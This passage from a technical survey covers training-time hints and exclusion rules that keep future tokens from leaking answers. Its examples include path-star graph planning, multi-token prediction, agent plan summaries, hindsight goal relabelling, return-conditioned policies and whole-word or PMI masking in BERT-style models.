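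The nearest existing experiment is the "Hinted" task of Trainin and colleagues, where the prompt reveals the leading node. Their left-to-right and diffusion models needed about the same number of examples to learn this version, whereas the left-to-right models needed far more on the original task. Revealing the leading node therefore removes the difficulty. The training loss also covered the prompt, so the models had to predict the revealed node before using it, much as they would have to predict $z$. But every test prompt supplied that node, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have found it themselves.

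### Algorithm traces and stories

The rule for path-star graphs depends on knowing exactly which token contains the decision, which is this clear in few other sequences. Thankaraj and colleagues also trained models on algorithm traces, which list the intermediate steps of a standard algorithm, and found that random spans mostly did better than spans chosen by a hand-made rule.

One possible reason is that a fixed rule always divides the work in the same place, while random spans give the model practice over many distances. A rule also reflects its designer's view of which later step matters most, which may be wrong. Either way, the result counts against the idea that good hints must be chosen carefully. It is weaker evidence about whether to exclude some tokens, since one can still choose at random from a restricted set.

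In stories, the hint is a passage from later in the text. The passage also stays in its original place, so the model can copy it from the hint when it gets there. Such copying could hide a failure to plan on a path-finding task, but in a story it is part of what the user wants, since a model given an ending should write toward it and then reproduce it. The text in between is harder to write, and the hint does not contain it.

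When nobody supplied a goal, evaluators preferred stories from models trained the ordinary way, so Trelawney's unaltered sequences were evidently not enough to preserve the quality of unguided stories in that comparison. This result is compatible with Bavarian and colleagues' success with the same half-and-half mixture in fill-in-the-middle training. They measured how well models predicted existing text, and a model can do that well and still write a less appealing story.

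### Predicting the future without inserting it

Trelawney needs an exclusion rule because it puts true future tokens into the model's input. Several related methods use future tokens only as targets, so they have nothing to exclude.

In multi-token prediction, the model has several outputs at each position and learns to predict the next $k$ tokens at once. If $q_m$ is the probability that the model gives to the right token $m$ places ahead, the loss at each position is

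$$-\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_k}{k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is ordinary training. Huang and colleagues found that $k = 2$ was enough to reach 100 per cent accuracy on graphs with two arms of five nodes, using 500,000 examples. At the start node of the example graph, the model must then predict both 1, three backward lookups from the goal, and 8, two lookups from it. Trelawney could insert 8 as a span, but here the model never receives 8 as a hint for 1, and during use it generates one token at a time without writing any span. It therefore learned to make the choice unaided. Random spans did not achieve this on ten-node paths, but because the path lengths differ, the results do not show which method is better.

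Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the path of the training signal. In their two-layer model, the extra output reads directly from the first layer, so that layer can learn to find the goal before the second layer has learned anything useful. Under ordinary training, each layer's signal depends on the other layer. They proved this for the three-node graph and saw the same attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes.

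The benefit varies widely between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with ordinary training to 87.5 per cent with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, where it must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent.

Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* that predicting a handful of tokens mostly captures short-range dependencies. They instead train an extra output to predict a summary of a longer stretch of the future, starting after the next token, which the main output already learns to predict. This resembles Trelawney's exclusion of the leading node, but the summary never enters the model's input, so including the next token would repeat an existing target without revealing an answer.

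Latent lookahead, like a self-generated span, lets the model do more computation before it commits to a hard token. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) have the model pause at selected positions and feed its internal state back into its input for several steps. They train each step to predict one of the coming tokens, starting with the next. The method substantially outperformed the baselines on mazes, Sudoku and ProsQA, a test of logical reasoning. Because the model conditions on its own internal predictions, it has no correct future token to copy, even during training.

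### Summaries of the future in agent training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, use inserted futures on a much larger scale. They train a two-billion-parameter model to act as an agent that searches for information or runs code over several turns. Their training data contains 200 billion tokens of recorded agent work. At randomly chosen steps, mostly in the research and mathematics records, they insert a description of what comes next. DeepSeek V3.1, a larger model, writes each description after seeing the rest of the record. The agent model learns to predict the description from the history alone, and then to predict the action that follows, so the inserted text is both a target and a hint, as in Trelawney.

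The descriptions are paraphrased plans, so Zhang and colleagues cannot exclude tokens by position. Instead, they tell the larger model to give "no spoilers" and to use placeholders such as "expect to find a candidate name" for anything the agent has yet to discover. But they also tell it to include the exact keywords of the immediate next action.

This restriction is the opposite of the path-star rule's. The plan should conceal the facts the agent will find later, but it may state the next step almost word for word. In one printed example, the plan contains the query "Alpha Blondy 17th studio album 2015", and the agent's next search uses exactly that query. The action is then easy to copy from the plan, and the hard part is writing the plan.

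The same example shows that a written instruction can be unreliable. The question is about an Ivorian reggae musician and gives only a nickname and some career details to identify him. The first plan, written before any search, already contains his name, Alpha Blondy.

Such a spoiler can cause harm other than copying. A path-star prompt determines the whole path, so the model can always work out a later node, but a search agent's history often does not contain the fact that the next search will find. Training the agent to predict that fact anyway rewards it for recalling the answer from memory or, failing that, making a confident guess. Placeholders avoid this. However, Zhang and colleagues do not compare plans with and without spoilers, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the rule.

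They do compare agents that write plans with agents that do not. The figures below are average scores on seven question-answering datasets, after further training on examples and then ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Recorded agent work used in training | Agent writes no plan | Agent writes a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| With descriptions of the future | 45.2 | 49.1 |

The pattern is a weaker version of the one on ten-node paths. After reinforcement learning, training on descriptions of the future helped when the agent wrote its own plan and slightly lowered the score when it did not. Before reinforcement learning, the descriptions had raised the score in both cases, from 37.4 to 41.8 with a plan and from 38.2 to 39.9 without one. The gains are modest, and some of them may come from the knowledge of DeepSeek V3.1, which wrote the descriptions, rather than from practice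 in looking ahead.

A well-formed plan is poor evidence that a model can look ahead. When Zhang and colleagues taught the planning format to a model trained on unaltered records, it followed the format 99.86 per cent of the time on search tasks, but its average score was 0.8 points lower than without plans. They found that its predictions could look plausible but have the wrong content.

In a later stage of reinforcement learning, they therefore reward the agent when keywords from its plan turn up in what happens next. They also reward it for stating a confidence that matches its success, and use that confidence to guide its actions. With all these changes, the average search score reached 50.6, and removing the keyword reward lowered it only to 50.1. The keywords in their examples may explain why the effect is so small. One list, "agent, target, biographical, fact, search", would suit almost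 any question about a person. When a plan avoids revealing the answer by staying this general, its keywords are likely to turn up whether or not the agent has foreseen anything.

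## Is blocking the shortcut what makes the task learnable?

When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct earlier nodes from GPT-2 large, it learned several path-star graphs. Hiding the nodes removes the Clever Hans cheat, but it also makes the model practise shorter walks. Either change could explain the improvement, so the result is not clear evidence that the cheat had caused the failure. In the earlier example, with start 7, goal 5 and arms 7-1-8-2-5 and 7-3-9-4-6, a model that cannot see the earlier nodes cannot use the forward lookup. It also has to predict 2 with one backward lookup from the goal and 8 with two, and these are shorter versions of the three-lookup walk to the leading node, 1.

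In 2025, Frydenlund argued that models learn the task through practice on smaller versions of the problem, which he calls task decomposition, and that blocking the shortcut is unnecessary. On his account, ordinary training fails because the correct nodes in the input "adulterate" the supervision, so targets that could have taught parts of the backward walk teach only the forward lookup.

### Learning with the shortcut still in place

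Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on graphs with two to five arms. Each model received 100 million freshly generated examples, and he ran each experiment with five random seeds. A trial counted as a success if the model wrote more than 95 per cent of the test paths correctly. With ordinary training, all 40 trials on arms of five or seven nodes failed. In 39 of them, the model learned the forward lookups but guessed the leading node. In the other, it did not learn the lookups.

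He then changed the training in several ways. The table adds up the successes for graphs with two, three, four and five arms.

| Change to training | Forward lookup in training | 5-node arms | 7-node arms | 9-node arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | available | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | not tested |
| Mask some answer nodes | blocked at some nodes | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Rank future nodes | available | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
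| Train on split trees | blocked at some nodes | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Mix path lengths up to this one | available | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Sample the goal from the arm | available | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | not tested |

Masking hides a random selection of the earlier answer nodes, so the model can still use the cheat wherever the previous node is visible. If the mask covers node 1, the model needs two backward lookups to predict 8. If the mask covers 8 but leaves 1 visible, the model can instead reach 2 with two forward lookups. This differs from the backward walk, and Frydenlund leaves open how much it helps.

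Ranking leaves every correct node in the input and adds a second training target. At each position, the model must score the remaining nodes of the arm in order and put all of them above the nodes of other arms. At the start node of the example, 1 should score highest, then 8, 2 and 5, with 3, 9, 4 and 6 below them. If node $j$ should rank above node $k$, and their scores are $s_j$ and $s_k$, the loss for the pair is

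$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - (s_j - s_k)\right)$$

which reaches zero once $j$ leads by at least 1. A model that has learned a single backward lookup can already put 2 above 4, so it gets credit for part of the walk. Ranking coped with longer paths than his other methods did, succeeding in 13 of 20 trials on 12-node arms and in 3 of 10 on 15-node arms. It goes beyond ordinary next-token prediction, however, because the model has to predict several future nodes at once.

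For the tree experiment, Frydenlund trained on graphs whose arms could split and tested on ordinary path-star graphs. Where an arm split, the model had to write the dead-end branch first and then jump back to the branch that led to the goal, so it had to tell the two branches apart, much as it would at the start of a two-arm graph. No edge connects the last node of the dead-end branch to the next node in the answer, so the forward lookup fails there. One in ten training graphs was still an ordinary path-star graph, because splitting an arm shortens the path and the model would otherwise not have trained on full-length paths.

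Training was much less successful on a second kind of tree, which had up to four branches at a split, and succeeded in 9 of 40 trials. Several orders of the dead ends were correct in these trees, so the training target spread its probability evenly over those orders. Frydenlund suspects that this taught the model to guess evenly between branches, which was the behaviour he was trying to remove.

Mixing path lengths is the cleanest test, because each example keeps the usual input, target and loss. For the five-node column, he drew lengths from two to five nodes. On a two-node path the leading node is the goal, and on a three-node path it is one lookup from the goal. The test graphs had mixed lengths too, but a model that solved every shorter path and guessed on the five-node ones would have scored at most 87.5 per cent and failed. All 15 trials failed when he kept the length at five nodes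 and varied the number of arms, which changes the number of wrong choices but doesn't give the model shorter paths to practise on.

### A sampled goal that sometimes gives the answer away

In the experiment closest to a leaking hint, Frydenlund changed only the goal in the prompt. During training, the goal was a node drawn uniformly at random from the correct arm, excluding the start, so it could be the leading node itself. The model still had to write the whole arm. At test time, the goal was always the arm's true end.

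In the example, the goal would be 1, 8, 2 or 5, each a quarter of the time. If it is 1, the model only has to detect that 1 is next to the start and copy it. If it is 8 or 2, the model needs one or two backward lookups. Three quarters of the examples therefore leak the answer. The models still learned the task in 16 of 20 trials on five-node arms: all ten trials with two or three arms, four of five with four arms, and two of five with five arms.

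The loss on the leading node suggests why. Suppose there are two arms, and the model guesses between them with equal probability whenever the goal is too far away for it to trace back.

| Backward lookups learned | Loss with the goal always at the end | Loss with a sampled goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed goal, the first two lookups earn nothing. With a sampled goal, each lookup lowers the loss by the same amount.

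Frydenlund ran the experiment to test a different conjecture, that the task is hard because the whole answer depends on one token of the prompt. If so, including several nodes of the arm in the prompt should have helped more than including one. It helped less on seven-node arms, with 3 successes in 20 against 12 for a single sampled node. He takes this as support for decomposition but allows that the extra nodes may have added enough noise to hide a benefit.

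The result depends heavily on the setting. When Frydenlund repeated the sampled-goal experiment under conditions like those of the original task, only 3 of 20 trials on five-node arms succeeded. He reused one million examples 100 times instead of generating new ones, drew node names from a pool of 100 instead of using only as many names as the graph had nodes, and put the start and goal after the edge list instead of before it. He made these changes together, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered most.

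The pool of names matters more than it may seem. With $N$ names, $n$ nodes and $d$ arms, Frydenlund counts the possible combinations of graph and goal as

$$\frac{N!}{(N-n)!} \times d$$

For two arms of five nodes, this gives about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ combinations with 100 names but only 725,760 with nine. In his setting, 100 million examples would cover each of those combinations more than 100 times, with the edges in different orders. The test graphs of this smallest shape were therefore not new in the way they were in 2024. Memorisation still probably doesn't explain his successes, because ordinary training failed on the same graphs, and the next-smallest shapes he used have more than ten billion combinations.

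The position of the start and goal can matter too. In Frydenlund's 2024 experiments, moving the start and goal to the front raised the number of successful trials on five-arm graphs from 1 of 11 to all 11 when the edges of each arm stayed together in the list. When the edges were fully shuffled, this move alone did not help.

### Why a similar augmentation failed

Frydenlund describes his experiment as the same one that Hu and colleagues tried without success, but the sampling differed. Hu and colleagues drew from the leading node through the second-to-last node. In the example, they could draw 1, 8 or 2, so the prompt could contain the answer but not the true goal, 5.

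The longest walk in these altered examples takes two lookups, while the test needs three. Hu and colleagues do not state whether they also kept examples with the true goal. If they kept none, their model was never trained on the problem it was tested on, or on any goal without an outgoing edge.

The rest of their set-up resembled the one in which Frydenlund succeeded 3 times in 20. They generated eight million examples in advance, drew names from a pool of 50, and put the start and goal after the edges. One of their three graph shapes had 20-node arms, longer than any on which his methods worked. Success in this task also varies so much between random seeds that a few runs could easily fail by chance. The failure is therefore weak evidence against sampled goals, whatever part shortcuts played.

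### Predicting backward as well as forward

The model that Hu and colleagues proposed, the Belief State Transformer, solved all three of their graph shapes, including the one with two arms of 20 nodes. It has two encoders. One reads the sequence up to some point, and the other reads a later part of it from the end backward. From both together, the model predicts the token after the first part and the token before the second. For a beginning $x_{1:i}$ and an ending $x_{i+k:T}$, the loss is

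$$-\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_{1:i},\, x_{i+k:T}) \;-\; \log p(x_{i+k-1} \mid x_{1:i},\, x_{i+k:T})$$

with $k \geq 2$. This condition is a minimal exclusion rule. At least one token must lie between the two parts, so neither part contains a token that the model has to predict.

The rule still allows the target's neighbours in the hint. If the first part stops at the start node, 7, and the ending is 8, 2, 5, the model can find 1 with one lookup from 8. This ending leaks the answer, and it is unavailable at inference, when the second encoder receives nothing. But training covers every valid pair of beginning and ending. With only 5 as the ending, the model must predict 2, and with 2, 5 it must predict 8, so it trains on each lookup in the backward walk separately.

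Hu and colleagues then removed the backward prediction and kept the ending as an input. The model went back to guessing between the arms. It could still read the correct later nodes during training, but it was no longer trained to predict which node came before them. Removing the backward encoder had the same effect, so the model needed both parts.

A belief state is a summary of the sequence so far that contains everything needed to predict the rest. Hu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind must form one, because it could generate the whole future from the summary by working back from the end. They also trained small networks to read future nodes from the models' internal states. On two arms of five nodes, these networks could recover every future node from the Belief State Transformer, but not from the ordinary model. Information about the last nodes appeared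 first in training, as one would expect if the model learned the walk one step at a time, starting from the goal. In its original form, though, the method trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary model on a set of children's stories.

Hu and colleagues also argue that the leading node is hard to learn alone because predicting it can require computing parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. They turn a string into a two-arm graph whose arms swap sides at every 1 and run straight on at every 0. An even number of swaps returns each arm to the side where it began, so a model that can predict the correct leading node can also compute the parity. Parity is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent, which makes the original failure less surprising. But the argument describes what a model can compute once it has solved the task. Training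 that also includes shorter walks may be much easier, just as parity becomes easier when a model learns the intermediate steps.

### Trees, several outputs and the graph description

Ordinary training succeeds on Huang and colleagues' branching trees, where the shortcut does not work. This seems to support the view that the shortcut had been the obstacle to learning.

But a branching path also decomposes the task. If the path has five nodes, the model needs three backward lookups from the goal to choose the first node after the start, two for the next node, one for the next, and none for the goal. A single tree therefore contains the same range of walks as Frydenlund's sampled goals, so the model's success with the tree fits both explanations.

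Training on the leading node alone blocks the shortcut without adding shorter walks, so it separates the two effects better. In Frydenlund's 2024 experiments, it failed in all 44 trials.

Multi-token prediction kept its lead on most of the trees, especially with little data or a small model, so its advantage does not come only from avoiding the shortcut. For the smallest path-star graph, with two arms of three nodes, Huang and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can solve the task by giving weights that do so. They then prove that ordinary training initially moves the weights in the wrong direction.

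At first the second layer has learned nothing and averages over every position in the prompt. The target is the middle node, which appears in the edge list but never in the prompt's goal position, so the gradient moves the first layer's attention away from the goal and toward the edge list. The extra output in multi-token prediction corrects this. The proof depends on a simplified model in which the first layer attends by position only and the layers learn one after the other. It adds a cause that neither the cheat nor decomposition fully covers, which is that training can discourage a useful first step until the next layer has learned to use it.

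Trainin and colleagues left the shortcut in place. Their left-to-right models had the full correct path in the input, with a fixed length and the usual goal. When the loss also covered the graph description, accuracy passed 95 per cent in most but not all graph settings within 50 million examples, a budget that had not been enough without this change.

The improvement is surprising because most of the description is random, which is why Frydenlund excluded the prompt from the loss in 2024. But parts of the description are predictable. Every node between the start and an arm's end appears in two edges, and the prompt's goal must be a node with no outgoing edge. To predict these parts well, a model has to track how the edges fit together, which probably helps it trace an arm. Trainin and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open, but the models learned to plan the path even though the forward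 lookup was available at every step after the leading node.

### How much decomposition explains

Decomposition explains why such different changes to training all helped, and why removing everything except the leading node did not. It also fits an experiment in which the model did not have to choose between arms. Frydenlund had models first write out the leading node and end of every arm. The models learned to put the leading nodes in numerical order but rarely learned which end belonged to each, and only 4 of 80 trials succeeded. Since each leading node is connected to exactly one end, he concludes that the hard part is tracing the arm, not choosing between arms.

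His stronger claim, that decomposition is necessary, is less well supported, and one of his own control experiments counts against it. He sorted the edge list so that each edge came after the one leading into it, and kept the path length, goal and cheat unchanged. With five-node arms, 18 of 20 trials succeeded. A left-to-right model can pass information only to later positions, so with shuffled edges it needs one rule for an edge whose neighbour came earlier and another for an edge whose neighbour comes later. Sorting the edges removes that difficulty without giving the model any shorter paths. The small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained on goals three edges away and the models of Trainin and colleagues also had no easier graphs to learn from.

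Decomposition does not explain the failures on larger graphs either. Mixed lengths should be close to ideal, because each path is one lookup longer than the last, yet successes fell from 20 in 20 to 4 in 20 when the maximum length rose from five nodes to seven. Frydenlund points out that many of the failed models had begun to beat chance and might have succeeded with more training. Mixed lengths also give the model only one useful target per example, the leading node, while masking can give several. Adding sampled goals raised successes on lengths up to nine nodes from 3 in 20 to 8 in 20. However, Frydenlund reports that Saparov and colleagues (2025) met similar limits on more general graphs, even when their models wrote out each step of the search. Reversed paths and the Belief State Transformer both worked with 20-node arms, so a long path does not always prevent learning.

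### What follows for exclusion rules

Blocking the shortcut is not always necessary to make the task learnable, and it is not enough on its own. An exclusion rule should therefore be judged by what the model still practices once the forbidden tokens are removed. If the sampled goal were always the leading node, the model could reach zero loss by copying it and would learn none of the walk. When the goal is the leading node only a quarter of the time, the other examples still train the model on the missing lookups.

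Frydenlund did not test a version that excluded the leading node as a goal, but the loss gives a rough idea of the effect. With 8, 2 and 5 equally likely as goals, the loss on the leading node would start at 0.69 and fall by 0.23 with each lookup learned, somewhat more than the 0.17 when 1 is also allowed. The exclusion might also remove an easy first step, in which the model learns to compare the goal with the neighbours of the start. This estimate suggests that the exclusion affects how efficiently the model learns the task rather than whether it can learn it, and the same may be true of Trelawney's ban on the leading node.

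Leaving out the hardest case could do more damage. Hu and colleagues' sampling could put the answer in the prompt but never the true goal, so the altered examples gave no practice at the full walk. A trainer who uses hints should include some examples that look exactly like the problem in use, with no extra help, and others whose difficulty falls between that problem and what the model can already do.

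Frydenlund expects the failure to be much weaker in complex tasks than in the path-star task, because small changes to that task made it learnable. He sees more risk in symbolic training data where each token follows directly from the one before, and warns that such data may become more common as developers train models on reasoning problems. Generated problems of the same size and form would be most at risk, because they include no easier versions from which a model could learn the steps.

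## Exclusion rules for future states, masked words and retrieved text

The path-star task is artificial, but the same problem can arise whenever a trainer builds the model's input from the record that contains the target. Robot trainers take a goal from later in a recording, trainers of masked language models leave the words around a hidden word visible, and trainers of retrieval models search the collection that the target sentence came from. In each case, the input can be so close to the target that the model needs to learn very little to connect them.

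### Goals one step away

Ghosh and colleagues treat a later state as the goal, a practice known as hindsight relabelling. Suppose a robot moves from square (3, 4) of a grid to square (3, 5), and the trainer chooses (3, 5) as the goal. The model can then find the action, one step north, by subtracting one square from the other. It learns what each action does, but nothing about walls or routes. If the goal is instead (9, 4), which the robot reached 40 steps later by going north around a wall, subtraction gives east, and the model has to learn about the wall to predict the move north.

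Near goals have the most reliable labels. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, point out that a recorded action is certain to be optimal only for reaching the next state. Over longer stretches the robot may have wandered, so its action was often a poor way to reach where it ended up. The trainer therefore has to balance easy examples with correct labels against hard examples with doubtful labels.

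The robot still receives a goal after training, so the model can keep relying on it. But training only on next-state goals never requires the model to find a route, so the model will be of little use when someone gives it a goal on the far side of the maze.

### How recent methods choose the distance

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, deliberately favour near goals. They take each goal from the same recording, $k$ steps after the action, with

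$$k = \lfloor u^{\alpha} H \rfloor + 1$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $H$ is the longest distance allowed. With $\alpha = 1$ every distance would be equally likely, but they use $\alpha = 2$. The added 1 acts as a minimal exclusion rule, because it stops the sampler from choosing the state the robot is already in.

A common alternative is geometric sampling, which moves forward through the recording and stops at each step with a fixed probability. The table compares the methods for a limit of 1,000 steps, assuming the recording is long enough and the geometric sampler has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step.

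| Distance to goal | Uniform | Geometric | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 steps or fewer | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 100 steps or fewer | 10.0% | 63.4% | 31.6% |
| 500 steps or fewer | 50.0% | 99.3% | 70.7% |

Squaring $u$ makes one-step goals about 32 times as common as under uniform sampling, yet nearly a third of the goals are more than 500 steps away. Vélez García and colleagues did not compare values of $\alpha$, so their results do not show whether 2 is a good choice.

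In *HorizonFlow* (Jang and Lee, 2026), a low-level controller predicts the next $n$ actions toward a goal that lies a fixed multiple of $n$ steps ahead. If the multiple is 3 and $n$ is 4, the controller predicts the first four actions toward a goal 12 steps away. With any multiple above 1, the goal lies beyond the next state even when the controller predicts only one action. Jang and Lee sample $n$ log-uniformly, so a length between 4 and 8 is about as likely as one between 32 and 64. Replacing this controller with a policy that imitates recorded actions lowered average success on navigation tasks from 94.2 to 67.8 per cent, although that change affected more than the goal distance.

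*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a distance by leaving the goal out of the network's input, so the goal cannot reveal the action. The network receives only the current state and estimates the value of every action for every goal on a fixed list. On a game with 512 goals, updating all of them at once slowed training by only 34 per cent compared with updating one. But the network also has to estimate values for the 511 goals not being pursued, and it did worse than ordinary goal-conditioned training on some easy goals. Matthews and colleagues got better results by using this network to teach a second one that does receive the goal.

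### Why near goals can still help

A goal that gives away the action also gives the model a reason to pay attention to goals. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, measure how much a goal $G$ reveals about an action $A$ when the model already knows the state $S$. This quantity is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(A;G\mid S) = H(A\mid S) - H(A\mid S,G)$$

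where $H$ stands for the remaining uncertainty. They prove that it never increases as the goal moves further into the future, provided that the recorded agent chose its actions from the current state alone. It falls when different actions can lead to the same later state.

Suppose a robot puts three cubes in their places in a random order, and the model must predict which cube it moves first. Without a goal, the uncertainty is log 3, or about 1.10 nats. If the goal is the state after one cube has been placed, the model can see which cube moved first, so no uncertainty remains. If the goal is the state after two, either cube could have been first, so the goal removes only about 0.41 nats. If it is the state after all three, the goal removes none of the uncertainty, because all six orders lead to the same arrangement.

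Zhou and colleagues then tested whether training on distant goals harms a model's ability to reach near ones. They gave each trained model ideal subgoals a fixed, short distance ahead, so the test stayed the same while the training distance varied. Models trained by imitation got much worse as their training goals became more distant. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which also estimate how valuable each action is, declined less. Every method got worse when the training goals included unrelated states.

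The models trained on distant goals had also become less sensitive to goals, even nearby ones. A small change in the goal altered their actions less, relative to a small change in the current state. Models therefore seem to learn to use the goal from training on near goals, which matters more here than how easy the prediction is. Similarly, in Frydenlund's result with sampled goals, examples that gave away the answer did no harm when mixed with others.

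Zhou and colleagues kept this benefit while training on distant goals. They first trained a teacher on near goals only, then trained the main model on distant goals and penalised it when its actions responded to changes in the current state differently from the teacher's. The success rate rose from 4 to 30 per cent on a three-cube task and from 40 to 57 per cent on a two-cube task.

A trainer can also leave out parts of the goal. A robot's full state includes the positions and speeds of its joints as well as the position of the cube, and the joint readings one step later may reveal the action almost directly. Vélez García and colleagues hide varying parts of the goal state during training and tell the model which parts count. Average success rose from 24.5 to 55.0 per cent on manipulation tasks but barely changed in simple mazes, where the state contains little besides the robot's position.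 They attribute the gain to the robot no longer having to reproduce irrelevant details, such as the state of its gripper. Their experiments do not show whether reduced leakage contributed.

Choosing a different distance cannot add behaviour that the recording lacks. *Learning Distance-Conditioned Object Transport for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation from a Single Motion Clip* (2026) gives the example of a robot that carries an object past an intermediate point. Relabelling that point as the goal does not teach the robot to stop there, because the robot kept going in the recording.

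### Outcome hints that reveal luck

The goals above were states that the agent reached. A hint can also contain the result of a chance event after the action, as in methods such as the Decision Transformer, where the hint is a total reward.

In a simple example, action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 5 or −15 with equal probability, so B's average reward is −5. A data set contains 1,000 tries of each action. About 500 tries gave a reward of 5, all from B. A model that learns to predict the action from the reward will therefore choose B whenever it is asked for a reward of 5, but its average reward will be −5 per try.

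*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a similar gambling problem to show why more data cannot correct this. The model is right to predict B when the hint is 5, since only B ever pays 5. But the tries with that hint are only those in which B won, so the model gets no examples of B losing when the hint is 5. In Karwowski and Douglas's two-trails example, by contrast, the model's predictions of its own later choices were wrong.

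Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve an outcome $z$ only if knowing $z$ does not change the odds of what the environment does next:

$$p(s_t \mid \text{history}) = p(s_t \mid \text{history}, z)$$

Here $s_t$ is the next state, and the history contains all earlier states and actions. In the example, B wins half of all tries but every try with a payoff of 5, so the payoff fails this test.

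The ESPER method removes luck from the hint. One network sorts the recordings into groups, and a second predicts the next state using the group label. Training rewards the first network for labels that help predict the agent's actions, and penalises it for labels that help the second network predict chance events. In the example, this should give one group for A and one for B. ESPER then replaces each payoff with its group's average, which is 1 for A and −5 for B. A payoff of 5 is then no longer an available target, and asking for the highest average leads to A.

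The table shows the best average scores on three games of chance, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-Learning is a standard method that estimates the value of actions instead of imitating them.

| Game | Payoff as hint | Group average as hint | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

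Paster and colleagues report two scores for Connect Four, 0.2 in their text and 0.8 in their table. A simpler network with the same kind of hint scored 0.24, which makes the lower figure more plausible. The opponent played perfectly, except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player that only stacked its pieces in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. A hint that the game ended in a win made this strategy look as good as sound play. In the game 2048, the model with payoff hints did no better with five million recorded steps than with 5 per cent of them.

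ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment to separate luck from skill, and training two networks against each other can be unstable.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that perfectly imitating the actions in successful recordings cannot lower the success rate if "success" means exactly what the trainer wants. Imitation becomes risky when the trainer uses a proxy for success, such as counting only a payoff of 5.

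Russo's way of turning payoffs into successes also works on the example. Rescale the payoffs so that −15 becomes 0, 1 becomes 0.8 and 5 becomes 1, and use each result as the probability of labelling that try a success. A then succeeds 80 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent. If the data contain equal numbers of both, a model that imitates the successes chooses A with probability

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

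and its average payoff rises from −2 to about −1.31. Imitating only the tries that paid 5 lowers it to −5. The improvement is small because the method changes behaviour only as far as the actions differ in their success rates. In a simulated choice among 100 actions, Russo found that counting only fairly high payoffs as successes improved results faster, but a threshold set too high selected volatile actions and made the average worse.

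Ordinary text generation mostly avoids this problem because the next state is the old text with the model's chosen token added. Luck matters again when the outcome depends on a search engine, another person or an unreliable grader.

### Hidden pieces of words and phrases

A masked language model learns by predicting hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, hid about 15 per cent of tokens at random. Its vocabulary included word fragments, so a rare name could take up three tokens. If the trainer hides only the middle fragment, the other two almost determine it, and the model can predict it without using the rest of the sentence. At BERT's masking rate, at least one of the other two fragments stays visible about 98 per cent of the time.

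Whole-word masking hides all the fragments of a chosen word at once. In 2019, Google released BERT models trained this way, without changing the overall share of hidden tokens. The large lower-case model's score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, rose from 91.0 to 92.8. Its accuracy on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, rose from about 86.1 to 87.1 per cent.

Fixed phrases leak in the same way. If a sentence contains "Buenos" followed by a hidden word, the model can fill in "Aires" without reading further. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *PMI-Masking*, extend the rule to such phrases by using pointwise mutual information, which compares how often words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For two words,

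$$\text{PMI}(w_1, w_2) = \log \frac{p(w_1 w_2)}{p(w_1)\,p(w_2)}$$

Suppose that in a million words of text "Buenos" and "Aires" each occur 20 times, always together. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 50,000, or about 10.8. If "the" occurs 50,000 times, "city" 300 times and "the city" 100 times, the PMI is only about 1.9. The trainer would hide "Buenos Aires" as a unit but hide "the" and "city" separately.

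A longer phrase such as "Buenos Aires is" would otherwise score highly just because it contains a strongly linked pair. To prevent this, PMI-Masking scores every way of splitting the phrase into parts and keeps the lowest score. Splitting off "is" gives a score near zero, so the three words do not count as a unit.

Levine and colleagues found that their method matched earlier masking methods in half the training time and gave consistently better results by the end. This fits the view that exclusion often affects how efficiently a model learns. When random masking hides one word of a two-word phrase, it hides the other only 15 per cent of the time, so most of the training examples for that phrase are too easy.

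Hiding more of the text has a similar effect without any list of phrases. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that masking 40 per cent of the text worked better than masking 15 per cent for large BERT models, and that random masking needs a higher rate than span or PMI masking. At 40 per cent, a nearby word that would give away a hidden word is itself hidden 40 per cent of the time. Masked diffusion language models typically draw a new masking rate for each example, from almost nothing to the whole text, so they train both with and without these local clues.

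### Retrieved documents that contain the answer

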